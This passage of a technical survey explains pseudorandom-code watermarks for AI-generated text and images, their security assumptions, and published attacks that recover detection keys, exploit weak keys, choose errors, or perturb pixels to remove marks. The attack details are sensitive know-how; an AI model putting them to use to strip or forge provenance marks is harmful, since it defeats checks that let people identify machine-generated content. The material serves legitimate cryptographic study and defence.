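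F gets a new input every time, so nobody without the key can tell its outputs from real randomness. But detection fails unless the opening is preserved word for word. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) estimate that typical model output has about one bit of entropy per word, so an opening with 128 bits of entropy takes about 128 words. If an editor changes 5% of the words at random, an opening of that length survives intact about one time in 700. An opening with 20 bits would survive more than a third of the time, but after roughly 1,000 answers, two would share the same opening, and the repeated random numbers would reveal the watermark.

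### A code that looks like noise

Christ and Gunn instead hide one pattern in every answer and spread it so widely that no particular passage has to survive. They take the random bits from an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it even if some bits change. This redundancy is usually easy to see, as in the simplest code, which repeats every bit three times in a row, but in a pseudorandom code only the holder of a secret key can find it.

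The redundancy consists of parity checks. Each check covers t positions in an n-bit string, and the string passes if those positions contain an even number of ones.

1. The owner draws r random checks and keeps them secret. They form a matrix P with one row per check and t ones in each row.
2. The owner draws g random strings that pass every check. These strings are the columns of a matrix G.
3. The owner draws a random string z, called the shift.

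To make a codeword, the owner adds up a random selection u of the columns of G, adds the shift, and flips a small share of the bits at random:

c = Gu + z + e mod 2

Any sum of strings that pass a check also passes that check, so Gu passes every check. The detector adds z to a suspect string to cancel the shift, then counts how many checks the result passes.

For example, a code with n = 6 might have two checks, one on positions 1, 3 and 4 and the other on positions 2, 3 and 6. The string 110111 passes both. Adding the shift 011010 turns it into 101101. If an editor then flips the fourth bit, the detector receives 101001 and adds the shift to get 110011, which fails the first check but passes the second. With thousands of checks, noticeably more than half still pass after a moderate number of errors.

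Without the shift, a string of zeros would pass every check, so the detector would flag it under any key. The shift makes any text fixed in advance pass or fail each check as if by a coin flip. The errors e are needed for secrecy, because without them an attacker who had collected slightly more than g codewords could write every new one as a combination of earlier ones.

Anyone with G and z can make codewords, but recognising them requires P. The owner can therefore publish G and z without revealing which texts carry the mark.

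### Why the checks must be sparse

A check on t bits still passes if an even number of those bits have changed. If each bit is wrong with probability p, this happens with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

Unmarked text passes half the checks on average, with a standard deviation of √r/2. Marked text therefore scores (1 − 2p)^t · √r standard deviations above chance. To reach 6 standard deviations on average, the detector needs 36/(1 − 2p)^(2t) checks. The table applies this formula to text with 10% of its bits wrong.

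| Positions in each check | Probability that a check passes | Checks needed | Possible checks on 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.756 | 137 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 7 | 0.605 | 820 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 12 | 0.534 | 7,600 | 2 × 10^51 |
| 17 | 0.511 | 71,000 | 3 × 10^70 |

Denser checks are much harder for an attacker to find, but the detector needs far more of them. They also require longer codewords, because a code with as many independent checks as bits has only one codeword, so its outputs cannot look random. Checks on 17 positions therefore need codewords of more than 71,000 bits.

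Christ and Gunn use a stricter threshold than 6 standard deviations in their proof. They flag a text only if the share of checks it passes exceeds 1/2 by more than r^(−1/4), where r is the number of checks. With 10,000 checks, the threshold is 60%, or 20 standard deviations above chance.

They let t grow in proportion to log n, the compromise between secrecy and robustness that planted XOR requires.

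### Steering the model with a codeword

To put a codeword into text, the program first has to treat the text as bits. It can write each token's number in binary, or give every token in the vocabulary one random bit. Suppose the model assigns probability q to the next bit being 1, and the codeword has x in that position. The program then writes 1 with probability

- 2xq, if q is at most 1/2
- 1 − 2(1 − x)(1 − q), if q is above 1/2

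With q = 0.7, the program always writes 1 when x = 1, and writes 1 with probability 0.4 when x = 0. A random x is 1 half the time, so the program writes 1 with overall probability (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, the same as the model's probability.

The written bit matches x with probability 1/2 + min(q, 1 − q), which is 0.8 here. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector can apply the checks to it without the prompt or the model.

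Every answer gets a fresh codeword, which avoids a trade-off in schemes that reuse secret lists of random numbers. In those schemes, storing more lists makes the answers more varied, but the detector has to compare a text with each list. If there are few enough lists for the detector to be usefully fast, an attacker can collect more answers than there are lists and notice the repetition. With a pseudorandom code, the detector's work doesn't grow with the number of marked answers. A long answer contains several codewords in a row, so the detector can recognize an excerpt that contains a whole one.

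A codeword can also carry a message, such as a digital signature. In one slow method, the owner sends a codeword for each 1 in the message and a random string for each 0. To save space, Christ and Gunn send only a short random seed this way. They encode the message with an ordinary error-correcting code, then mask the result with a long pseudorandom string generated from the seed. The mask hides the ordinary code's redundancy, and for long messages the seed adds almost nothing to the length.

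### Why the text needs entropy

If q is 0 or 1, the bit carries no mark, for the same reason a token certain to be chosen can't carry one. Less extreme values only weaken the mark, and the damage combines with other errors. If the sources of error are independent, their factors 1 − 2p multiply.

If every bit has q = 0.3 or 0.7, the factor is 0.6. The owner's noise flips 5% of the bits (a factor of 0.9) and an editor flips 10% (a factor of 0.8). The product is 0.432, so with checks on three positions the detector needs about 5,500 checks instead of 137. If every q is 0.1 or 0.9, it needs about 4 million.

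Writing tokens in binary makes this worse. A token from GPT-4's vocabulary takes 17 bits, but if the text has one bit of entropy per word, most of those bits are nearly certain given the context.

The cryptography doesn't impose this requirement. Abdalla and Vershynin describe a scheme for services that keep the model private. Even attackers with unlimited computing power can't detect the watermark. At each step, the owner secretly colours half the vocabulary green and the other half red, and a coin flip determines which colour to favour. The program pairs the most likely green token with the most likely red one, the second most likely green with the second most likely red, and so on. In each pair, it moves probability equal to the smaller of the two tokens' probabilities from the disfavoured token to the favoured one.

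For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first and last are green while the other two are red. If the coin favours green, the probabilities become 0.8, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. If it favours red, they become 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. These two distributions average to the original, but the marked text contains tokens of the favoured colour more often than unmarked text would.

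If one token has nearly all the probability, a watermark can barely influence which token is chosen. Abdalla and Vershynin therefore assume that the other tokens have enough probability on average. If the other tokens have half the probability, their theorem guarantees false positive and false negative rates of 1% for texts of at least about 59,000 tokens. Most of that length comes from a loose factor of 20 in the proof, without which about 150 tokens would be enough.

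The scheme needs no hardness assumption, but its key must contain a new colouring for every token the owner will ever mark. If the owner reused the key, two answers would favour the same tokens at the same positions. A pseudorandom code allows the owner to use a short key instead, but it requires a hardness assumption.

### The proof of undetectability

Christ and Gunn change the marked model step by step into the original one, and no efficient attacker can notice any of the changes.

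1. They replace G, whose columns pass the secret checks, with a completely random matrix. An attacker who noticed would have detected the hidden checks.
2. They replace every codeword with a random string. The rows of G and the bits of Gu + e are exactly samples of learning parity with noise (LPN) with the secret u, so an attacker who noticed would have solved LPN.
3. They run the sampling rule on these random strings, which produces the original model's distribution exactly.

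LPN is supposed to be hard even for someone who knows the matrix, which is why the owner can publish G. Christ and Gunn justify replacing G in two ways, and the code is secure if either of these assumptions holds:

- LPN with secrets of n bits is hard for attackers who have 2^O(√n) time.
- LPN and planted XOR are both hard for attackers who have polynomial time.

Under the assumption that includes planted XOR, G has many columns, and detecting a hidden check in G is the planted XOR problem. Christ and Gunn show that if hiding one check is safe, hiding many is also safe.

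To rely on LPN alone, the construction gives G only about (log n)² columns. A random matrix that narrow has many sparse checks by accident. For example, with n = 65,536, t = 16 and g = 128, there are about 2^212 ways to choose 16 positions, and the 128 columns all pass a given check with probability 2^−128, so about 2^84 checks hold in a random matrix. Even an attacker with unlimited time can't distinguish the owner's checks from the accidental ones.

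The drawback is that u now has only g bits, so the owner relies on LPN with a very short secret. Since g is about (log n)², an attacker running in time polynomial in n has about 2^O(√g) time, which explains the form of the assumption. The method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman doesn't contradict it, because its running time of 2^O(n/log n) is well above 2^O(√n) for large n. But at the size in the example, the elimination attack would need only about 26 million attempts if 1/8 of the bits are wrong.

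### Other assumptions for the same kind of code

In *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024) try to rely less on planted XOR, which they consider the most vulnerable part of the original construction. In their version of the assumption, which is meant to be weaker, the hidden rows only have to add up to almost zero, so an attacker has to find a pattern that is itself noisy. In exchange, LPN has to be hard at an error rate that shrinks as n grows. They say they have only minor evidence that the new assumption is weaker.

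They also build a code from two assumptions. The first, called planted hyperloop, is that an attacker can hardly detect a group of about log n links, each joining three points, hidden in a random network whose links each join five points. The second is that a generator proposed by Oded Goldreich, which computes each output bit from five input bits, is secure. The resulting code has a public key and tolerates any constant error rate below 1/2. However, an attacker's advantage only has to approach zero as n grows, possibly as slowly as 1/log n, which is far from negligible.

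Ghentiyala and Guruswami's most unusual code needs no unproven assumption, because its security proof covers only attackers with limited memory. The attacker reads codewords as a stream, runs in polynomial time and can store somewhat fewer than n^1.5 bits, where n is the codeword length. For 10,000-bit codewords, that is about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Ghentiyala and Guruswami acknowledge that this is unlikely to be practical, since most generative models themselves use more memory.

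### Attackers who have seen marked text

Christ and Gunn's robustness proof doesn't cover attackers who have seen marked text. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach illustrate this gap with a hypothetical model that marks its answers unless the prompt contains the mark. An attacker who has never seen marked text can't exploit this, but a user who pastes one marked answer back in as a prompt gets unmarked text without editing anything.

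Alrabiah and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code withstands attackers who have seen marked text, and even those who have the public key. Their argument uses the huge number of accidental checks. An attacker who has only G can't tell which of the roughly 2^84 sparse checks in the example are the owner's, so the effect is the same as if the owner chose them at random after the attacker had decided which bits to change. They show that if the attacker changes fewer than half the bits, by some fixed margin, clearly more than half of all these sparse checks still pass, and the same is then almost certainly true of the owner's sample.

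The limit is 1/2 because an attacker who may change half the bits can turn any codeword into a random string. For codes that carry a 0 or a 1, the limit is 1/4. A codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1 differ in about half their positions, so an attacker can build a string that differs from each in about a quarter of positions. The decoder can't return both messages for that string.

An attacker who can query the detector might learn about the key from its answers on texts near the detection threshold. An ideal pseudorandom code prevents this by making that threshold sharp.

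1. The encoder draws a random seed and applies F to the seed and the message. The result supplies a tag and all the randomness for the encoding.
2. It encodes the seed, the message and the tag together.
3. The detector recovers all three from the suspect string and verifies the tag.
4. It then recomputes the original codeword and accepts only if the suspect string is within the allowed distance.

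An attacker could predict each of the detector's answers by comparing the submitted string with the codewords received earlier, and so learns nothing new from them. Alrabiah and colleagues achieve this for any error rate below 1/4, assuming that LPN is hard for attackers with 2^O(√n) time. If the encoding key is public, their code tolerates a smaller constant error rate, and the proof treats a hash function as perfectly random. All these results cover changed bits but not inserted or deleted ones.

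### Insertions and deletions

Deleting one word near the start of a text shifts every later bit, so the detector applies its checks to the wrong positions. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each bit of the codeword with a random block of T bits whose majority equals that bit. For example, 1011010 could represent a 1, since it has four ones and three zeros. The detector cuts the text into equal blocks and takes the majority bit of each.

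In a random block, one value typically outnumbers the other by about √T, so the majority often stays the same even if the boundaries have moved slightly. Where the majority does change, the underlying code can correct it like an ordinary bit error. This method withstands the emoji attack even if the emojis are at random places. But it requires text with few repeated words, and T has to be much larger than the number of blocks, so a codeword of 1,000 bits grows to well over a million bits.

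*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra, presents a watermark designed to remain detectable even when an editor chooses the insertions and deletions. Each symbol in the code identifies a position in a hidden binary codeword, so the detector can use the symbol wherever it ends up in the text. The construction assumes that there are pseudorandom functions whose output depends on only about log n of their n input bits. It also needs an alphabet that grows with the length of the code, so every token must have enough entropy to select one of many symbols, which is more than real text has.

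*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) presents the first pseudorandom codes with a binary alphabet that tolerate a constant rate of arbitrary edits. The construction starts from Reed–Solomon codes, whose codewords list the values of a polynomial. Modulo 7, for example, the polynomial 2 + 3x takes the values 5, 1, 4, 0, 3 and 6 at x = 1 to 6. The owner disguises such a list by secretly reordering its positions, relabelling the symbols in each position, and replacing a constant share of them with random ones. Under the permuted codes conjecture, the resulting lists look random to anyone without the key.

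Each part of the disguise is necessary. Reed–Solomon codes without the random errors are vulnerable to known attacks. Christ and colleagues found an attack that works when the symbols are not relabelled. The attacker looks for a simple polynomial equation that the symbols satisfy at every position. Without reordering, a binary code is insecure. Relabelling a bit either flips it or leaves it alone, so adding two codewords cancels the flips, and an ordinary decoder then recognises the result.

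To withstand edits, the encoder writes each symbol in binary next to its position number. Many of these short pieces remain nearly intact after scattered edits. The detector examines every short stretch of text, lists all the pieces it could have come from, and looks for a polynomial that matches enough of them. It succeeds even if the attacker has the key and unlimited computing power. An owner could therefore publish the detection key without making the mark easier to remove, although others could then forge the mark unless it also carried a signature.

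The theorem guarantees robustness only to a tiny rate of edits. If the text has α bits of entropy per binary token, that rate is about α^7, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is 0.8% at α = 0.5, and about two edits per billion bits if one bit of entropy is spread over a 17-bit token.

The conjecture also has limited support. It follows from the permuted puzzles conjecture, which cryptographers introduced for private database searches, but that conjecture is fairly new. Christ and colleagues prove that a small number of codewords, about log n, are practically random if the alphabet has a fixed size. Their proof doesn't cover the Reed–Solomon codes they use against edits, because the alphabet of those codes grows with their length.

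All earlier pseudorandom codes have a hidden pattern involving about log n positions or links, which allows attacks in quasi-polynomial time. The new code has no such small pattern to search for, and Christ and colleagues think that breaking it may take 2^(n^c) time for some constant c.

| Scheme | Assumption | Changes it provably survives |
|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023 | One-way functions | Cropping to a long enough unbroken passage |
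| Christ and Gunn, 2024 | LPN against 2^O(√n) time, or LPN and planted XOR | Any constant rate of changed bits below 1/2; random deletions |
| Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2024 | Planted hyperloop and Goldreich's generator | Any constant rate of changed bits below 1/2 |
| *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, 2024 | Pseudorandom functions that depend on about log n bits | A constant rate of edits, if every token has high entropy |
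| Alrabiah and colleagues, 2024 | LPN against 2^O(√n) time | Changed bits below 1/4, by an attacker who queries the encoder and detector |
| Christ and colleagues, 2025 | Permuted codes conjecture | A small constant rate of edits, by an attacker who has the key |

No scheme in the table promises to survive a paraphrase that replaces most of the words.

### Which assumptions can be enough

The later schemes need more specialised assumptions than the 2023 watermark's one-way functions because they tolerate a higher error rate. Ghentiyala and Guruswami observed that one-way functions are enough for a code if the error rate shrinks towards zero as the code gets longer. The encoder draws many random strings s and writes each one followed by F(s), and the detector looks for at least one pair that still matches.

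This fails at a constant error rate. The strings s must practically never repeat, so their length has to grow faster than log n. But a pair's chance of surviving falls exponentially with its length, so for one pair to survive in a text of reasonable size, the length can't grow faster than log n.

Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) proved in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* that no pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors can get its security from a one-way function, public-key encryption or even an idealised form of program obfuscation, if the designer uses these tools as black boxes, without exploiting how they work inside.

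The proof treats the tool as a table of random answers that the encoder and decoder share. The decoder uses the noisy string it receives to choose which entries to look up. Random errors spread these choices across many entries, so the decoder almost never looks up an unpredictable entry that the encoder used. The few predictable entries fit into the key. The remaining lookups are useless, so Garg and colleagues can remove the table without breaking the code. That would leave a code with a short key and codewords that look random even to an attacker with unlimited time, which is impossible.

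This limit applies to watermarks as well as codes, because every robust and undetectable watermark contains a pseudorandom code. Alrabiah and colleagues explain this by asking a watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". Each answer is a binary string that looks random, but the detector recognises it even after errors, so the model acts as the encoder.

The theorem doesn't apply to LPN or the permuted codes conjecture, because designers use their algebraic structure directly. It is still unknown whether LPN or learning with errors (LWE) can give a code that resists attackers with more than quasi-polynomial time. Christ and colleagues also don't know how to give their code a public encoding key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, a 2026 paper, addresses public-key codes that must withstand edits.

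## How secure pseudorandom codes are at practical lengths

Christ and Gunn's proof is asymptotic, so it shows only how the number of operations an attack takes grows with the code's length n. An owner who watermarks an essay or a picture has one fixed n and needs to know the number at that length.

If each secret parity check covers t = ½ log₂ n positions, the shortcut for planted XOR, which looks for matching sums, takes about n^(t/2) = 2^((log₂ n)²/4) steps. This grows faster than any polynomial in n, but it is only 2^49 for n = 16,384 and reaches 2^100 when n is about a million. If the owner fixes t at 3 to make the mark more robust, the shortcut takes only polynomial time and the proof no longer applies.

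*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first count of the operations needed to attack this code at realistic sizes. It covers Christ and Gunn's text watermark and an image watermark built on the same code.

### The image watermark as a target

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) embeds the code in images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. A codeword sets the signs of the 16,384 Gaussian numbers in the starting noise, while their magnitudes stay random. The detector estimates the signs from the image and applies the secret checks.

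Gunn and colleagues recommend t = 7 for cryptographic undetectability but used t = 3 in most experiments, because the mark survives more editing at t = 3. If editing leaves 30% of the signs wrong, a marked picture scores about 8 standard deviations above chance at t = 3 but only 0.2 at t = 7.

Gunn and colleagues warn that their settings give no guarantee against a motivated attacker, and they describe an attack that needs no part of the key. The attacker tests sets of positions until the signs at one set have the same parity in most of the marked pictures, as they would for a secret check. When each check covers three positions (t = 3), there are about 7 × 10^11 possible sets, and roughly 15,800 of them are secret checks, so the attacker finds one after about 46 million tries on average. About 200 pictures are enough to recognise it. Even with 7.4% of the signs wrong, the rate that Wang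 and colleagues measured, a secret check gives the same parity in about 81% of pictures. At t = 7 the search would take about 2^72 tries, though Gunn and colleagues did not look for faster methods.

### Recovering part of the key

Wang and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who knows the matrix G and the shift z, as if the owner had published them. Their first attack breaks undetectability by applying the matching-sums shortcut to G to find some of the secret checks. At t = 3, the attacker compares sums of two rows from the first half of G with single rows from the second half.

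A few checks are enough to detect the mark, so the attacker needs only part of each list. The cost is about

g · α · C(n/2, ⌈t/2⌉)

where g is the number of columns of G, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and α is the share of the first list that the attacker has to compute. For a text code with n = 131,072, t = 3 and g = 48, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The first half of G has 65,536 rows, which form about 2.15 billion pairs.
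2. The owner has 129,761 checks. About three in eight of them, or 48,700, have two positions in the first half and one in the second.
3. Finding one of these takes a share of α ≈ 0.000025. The attacker compares about 53,800 sums with the same number of single rows.
4. Each row has 48 bits, so the cost is 53,800 × 48 ≈ 2.6 million operations, or 2^21.3.

The attacker then applies the recovered checks to text or images watermarked under the same key. Against the image scheme, the attack takes about 2^22 operations at t = 3 and 2^45 at t = 7, so even the recommended setting gives less than 46 bits of security.

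In the service Gunn and colleagues describe, the provider keeps the whole key secret, including G, so this attack does not apply directly. An outsider sees only codewords with errors, which keep the sums from matching exactly. Hiding G makes a large difference at t = 7, but at t = 3 the simple search through sets of positions is already fast. Christ and colleagues, including Gunn, acknowledged in 2025 that motivated attackers can often learn the detection key at practical settings.

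### Keys with repeated rows

The second attack also breaks undetectability, but it exploits how the software generates keys. The text scheme fills 1% of G's rows at random and makes every other row the sum of t − 1 of those. At n = 131,072, there are 1,311 random rows, which form only about 859,000 pairs. With t = 3, the software picks a pair for each of the other 129,761 rows, so thousands of rows match another row.

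If two rows of G are identical, the corresponding two bits of every codeword are equal before errors. With 20% of the bits wrong, they still agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Practically every key has identical rows at t = 3 and t = 4, but only about one key in 15 does at t = 5, and one in 3,800 at t = 6. An attacker willing to target any owner can search many public keys for a weak one.

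The image software builds each row from all earlier rows, which makes repeats rarer, but at t = 3 nearly every key still has some. At t = 4, Wang and colleagues' formula predicts one weak key in 228, but they found three among 128. The formula counts only rows built from the same three earlier rows. It leaves out repeats that arise when one row helps to build another, and these make weak keys about four times as common.

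### Errors in the worst places

The third attack breaks robustness. Suppose 10% of a codeword's bits are already wrong and an editor flips 20% at random. Some flips repair earlier errors, so only 26% end up wrong. An attacker who knows where the errors are can avoid them and make 30% of the bits wrong with the same number of flips. If the decoder tolerates up to 28% errors, it finds the mark after the random edits but not after the attack.

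The attacker locates the errors with the elimination attack on LPN, which here needs g correct positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes (1 − p)^(−g) · n³ operations, where p is the share of wrong bits. For text codes of up to 2^17 bits, that is 2^72 to 2^74 operations, almost regardless of t, and they conclude that no choice of t gives more than 75 bits of security.

The true figure is probably much lower. The factor n³ accounts for 51 of those bits, but solving a system with only g unknowns takes about g³ steps. Replacing n³ with g³ lowers the estimates to between 38 and 46 bits.

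The table gives Wang and colleagues' own figures. For repeated rows, the cost includes the search for a weak key.

| Attack | Property it breaks | Text code, n = 2^17, t from 3 to 14 | Image code, n = 2^14, t from 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering some checks | Undetectability | 2^21 to 2^100 | 2^22 to 2^45 |
| Repeated rows | Undetectability | 2^23 to 2^94 | 2^23 to 2^56 |
| Chosen errors | Robustness | 2^72 to 2^74 | 2^49 to 2^57 |

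### Tests on DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues tested the text watermark on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, using answers of 1,024 tokens, or 18,432 bits. They found that the watermark hardly works on readable text. Christ and Gunn's decoder did not detect it at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random). At 1.4 the decoder detected the watermark in 60% of answers, but these often mixed languages and were hard to read. At 1.6 and 1.8 detection improved, but the text was nearly unreadable.

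The decoder's strict threshold is partly responsible. At this length it is 23 standard deviations above chance, so with t = 3 the decoder tolerates about 22% wrong bits. With a threshold of 6 standard deviations, it would tolerate 32%. Even the lower threshold would not make detection work on ordinary text, which has too little entropy. If only one bit in each 18-bit token were random, the detector would need more than a billion checks.

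They therefore tested the attacks on text that DeepSeek generated at a temperature of 1.8, regardless of its quality. For each setting they generated 128 keys, with 16 texts or pictures per key. An attack succeeded on a key if it found at least one check or one pair of repeated rows.

| Target and attack | t | Keys on which it succeeded | Marked output recognised | Unmarked output flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
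| DeepSeek, recovered checks | 3 | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, recovered checks | 4 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, repeated rows | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, repeated rows | 4 | 63% | 59% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion, recovered checks | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion, recovered checks | 4 | 78.9% | 66% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion, repeated rows | 3 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion, repeated rows | 4 | 2.3% | 100% | 0% |

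The 61% in the first row is largely due to the cut-off. About 20% of the bits in these texts were wrong, so a three-position check passes 60.8% of the time, just above the attackers' 60% cut-off.

An attack can work without the provider's exact image model. When Wang and colleagues read the signs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 2.1, they could still detect 95% of watermarked images from repeated rows and 61% from recovered checks.

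They also removed the mark from pictures made with t = 3 by making small changes that pushed the signs away from the codeword. Changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255 removed it from 67 of 100 pictures, and a limit of 16 removed it from 96. This step requires the error-free codeword. They estimated that finding it would take 2^57 operations, but they counted only the 1.8% of bits that the scheme flips on purpose. With 7.4% of bits wrong, an attacker who picked positions at random would need about 2^63 guesses, compared with 2^15 at 1.8%.

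Recovering only part of the key is faster. In *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), largely the same team tried to recover 10,000 checks for each of 100 image keys. Using the checks they recovered and the ordinary decoder, they read 97.99% of the hidden messages, in an attack they estimated at about 2^28 operations. Anyone who can decode a picture this way can also compute its clean codeword. The messages may also be sensitive, since a provider could store user IDs in them.

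### Repairs and the lengths they need

Key recovery gets harder as the code length n and the number of positions per check t increase. According to Wang and colleagues, it takes about 2^128 operations when t = 11 and n = 2^26, or when t = 15 and n = 2^20. But at n = 2^20, raising t from 3 to 15 lowers the share of wrong bits that the original decoder tolerates from about 30% to 8%.

The repair prevents repeated rows by choosing the checks first, at random from all positions, and then calculating a matching G. Generating a key then takes about n³ steps instead of n². This doesn't work at t = 3, because about nine pairs of checks would still share two positions. In each pair, the two unshared positions would always carry equal bits. The repair therefore also needs denser checks.

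For images, they recommend deliberately flipping more bits, which makes the errors harder to locate. They also advise against decoding messages directly from the checks, because this works only if t is small. Christ and Gunn's method for carrying messages doesn't have that restriction.

The main defence against chosen errors is a longer code. At n = 2^24, the attack takes at most 2^122 operations for any t, so 128 bits of security requires a longer code. If elimination takes g³ steps rather than n³, the required length rises to roughly 2^32.

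Even 2^24 bits is far more than one answer normally holds. At 18 bits per token, it takes about 932,000 tokens, and at the generous 32 bits that Wang and colleagues allow, it takes 524,288. They give the output limit of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as 32,768 tokens. Context windows are larger, but they have to hold the prompt as well as the answer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils 5X Expansion for Claude’s Prompt Window* reported in August 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4's window had grown to one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A single codeword at 18 bits per token would nearly fill it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with a window of ten million tokens, would have room, but few users want an answer that long. For pictures, the largest starting block that Wang and colleagues consider has 65,536 numbers, or 2^16.

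Later work has not produced a shorter code with 128 bits of security. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* uses the existing codes as building blocks, so those codes must be secure at the chosen length. According to the October 2026 paper, most other constructions have no published parameters.

### Whether a watermark needs 128 bits

Engineers aim for 128 bits of security in encryption partly because an attacker can store a ciphertext for decades and still learn everything inside by breaking it. Breaking a watermark usually reveals only that a machine made a text or picture, and someone who wants to remove the mark from one essay can paraphrase it instead. One can therefore argue that attacking the code only has to be harder than the alternatives.

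Gunn and colleagues similarly consider their image scheme undetectable enough for its main uses, but not for steganography, where the existence of a message must stay secret. One of those main uses is marking pictures without making them worse, and their evidence for this is good. They trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The same classifier learned to detect every other scheme they tested. Even if a deliberate search could find the pattern, it is unlikely to bother a viewer.

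The argument is reasonable at 75 bits, where a million processor cores, each performing ten billion operations a second, would need about six weeks for 2^75 operations. It is much weaker at the image scheme's actual settings, since one such core performs 2^22 operations in under a millisecond and 2^45 in about an hour. The attacker also has to recover the checks only once, because one key marks many pictures. They could then publish a tool that detects all of those pictures, whereas a paraphraser has to start again with every text.

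*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* proposes an image watermark, CECMark, that protects the hidden message but gives up the proof of undetectability. For each image, the program draws a random 64-bit number, encodes it with an ordinary error-correcting code and adds a fixed secret string. It then encodes the message and masks it with bits that the ChaCha20 cipher generates from a 256-bit key and the random number. Wang and colleagues tested three versions under 56 kinds and strengths of editing. On average, these versions recovered the complete message in 80–83% of images, compared with 73% for Gunn and colleagues' watermark at t = 3.

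CECMark's 256-bit security covers only the message's content. Adding the first parts of two marked pictures cancels the fixed string and leaves a codeword of a public code, which anyone can recognise despite some errors. The scheme suits a provider who wants to hide user IDs but doesn't mind if others can tell that a picture is marked.

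## Image watermarks from continuous learning with errors

A diffusion model starts each image from Gaussian noise, and the homogeneous form of CLWE hides a pattern in that kind of noise. Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena used this to build the image watermark CLUE-Mark. They prove that finding the mark without the key would require solving CLWE, whose hardness rests on worst-case lattice problems. The owner doesn't have to retrain or change the model.

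### Two older ways to mark the noise

Yuxin Wen and colleagues published the Tree-Ring watermark in 2023. The owner applies a Fourier transform to the starting noise, which rewrites it as a sum of waves, and replaces some of the waves with a fixed pattern of rings. The detector estimates the noise from the picture and looks for the rings. Every picture made with the same key has the same rings, and *SemBind* (2026) notes that Tree-Ring has no provable guarantee of undetectability.

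*Gaussian Shading* (2024) hides a 256-bit message. It copies each bit 64 times to fill the 16,384 positions of the noise and encrypts the copies. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one noise value, while its size stays random. The detector decrypts the recovered signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if 30% of the signs are wrong, the vote fails for fewer than one bit in a thousand.

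Encrypted bits look random, so one picture reveals nothing. But the cipher needs a nonce, a number used only once, and the detector has to know it. The original program drew a new key and nonce for every picture, so a detector can't know which ones belong to a picture found online. Wang and colleagues point out that if the owner reuses the same key and nonce, the same message always produces the same signs. *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* also finds problems in the scheme's key management and in its proof that the mark doesn't reduce image quality, and offers a new proof.

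### How CLUE-Mark places the layers

The key is a random direction w in n dimensions. With n = 32, marking a picture takes four steps.

1. The program draws 16,384 Gaussian numbers and splits them into 512 blocks of 32.
2. It moves each block y along w until γ⟨w, y⟩ is almost a whole number.
3. It reassembles the blocks and applies an inverse wavelet transform.
4. The model turns the result into a picture in the usual way.

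A simple wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, then repeats this on the sums at larger scales. If a and b are independent Gaussian numbers of equal width, so are the results. Hiding the pattern among the transformed numbers therefore doesn't make it easier to find.

For step 2, let γ′ = √(β² + γ²), where γ sets how finely the layers repeat and β sets how thick they are. The program rounds γ′⟨w, y⟩ to the nearest whole number k, draws a Gaussian error z of width β, and changes the projection of y onto w to

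(z + kγ/γ′)/γ′

For small β, this is almost exactly k/γ. In two dimensions, take w = (0.6, 0.8), γ = 2 and the block y = (0.35, 0.20), whose projection onto w is 0.37. Doubling it gives 0.74, so k = 1, and with z = 0.004 the new projection is 0.502. The program moves the block by 0.132 along w, to about (0.429, 0.306).

The detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, applies the wavelet transform and computes the fractional part of γ⟨w, y⟩ for each block. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in an unmarked image, but cluster near 0 or just below 1 in a marked one. The two ends count as close together because fractional parts wrap around at 1.

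The Rayleigh test measures this by averaging arrows of length 1, one pointing towards each value's place on the circle. For m values drawn uniformly at random, the average arrow is longer than r with probability about exp(−mr²). With 512 blocks, about one unmarked picture in 800 million reaches a length of 0.2. Another version of the paper uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of values with a uniform one.

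### The proof of undetectability

Suppose a distinguisher D can separate marked pictures from unmarked ones. A CLWE solver receives a box that returns either Gaussian or layered vectors, and uses D as follows.

1. When D requests a picture for some prompt, the solver takes 512 vectors from the box.
2. It assembles them, applies the inverse wavelet transform, runs the model on the prompt and gives D the picture.
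3. It copies D's verdict.

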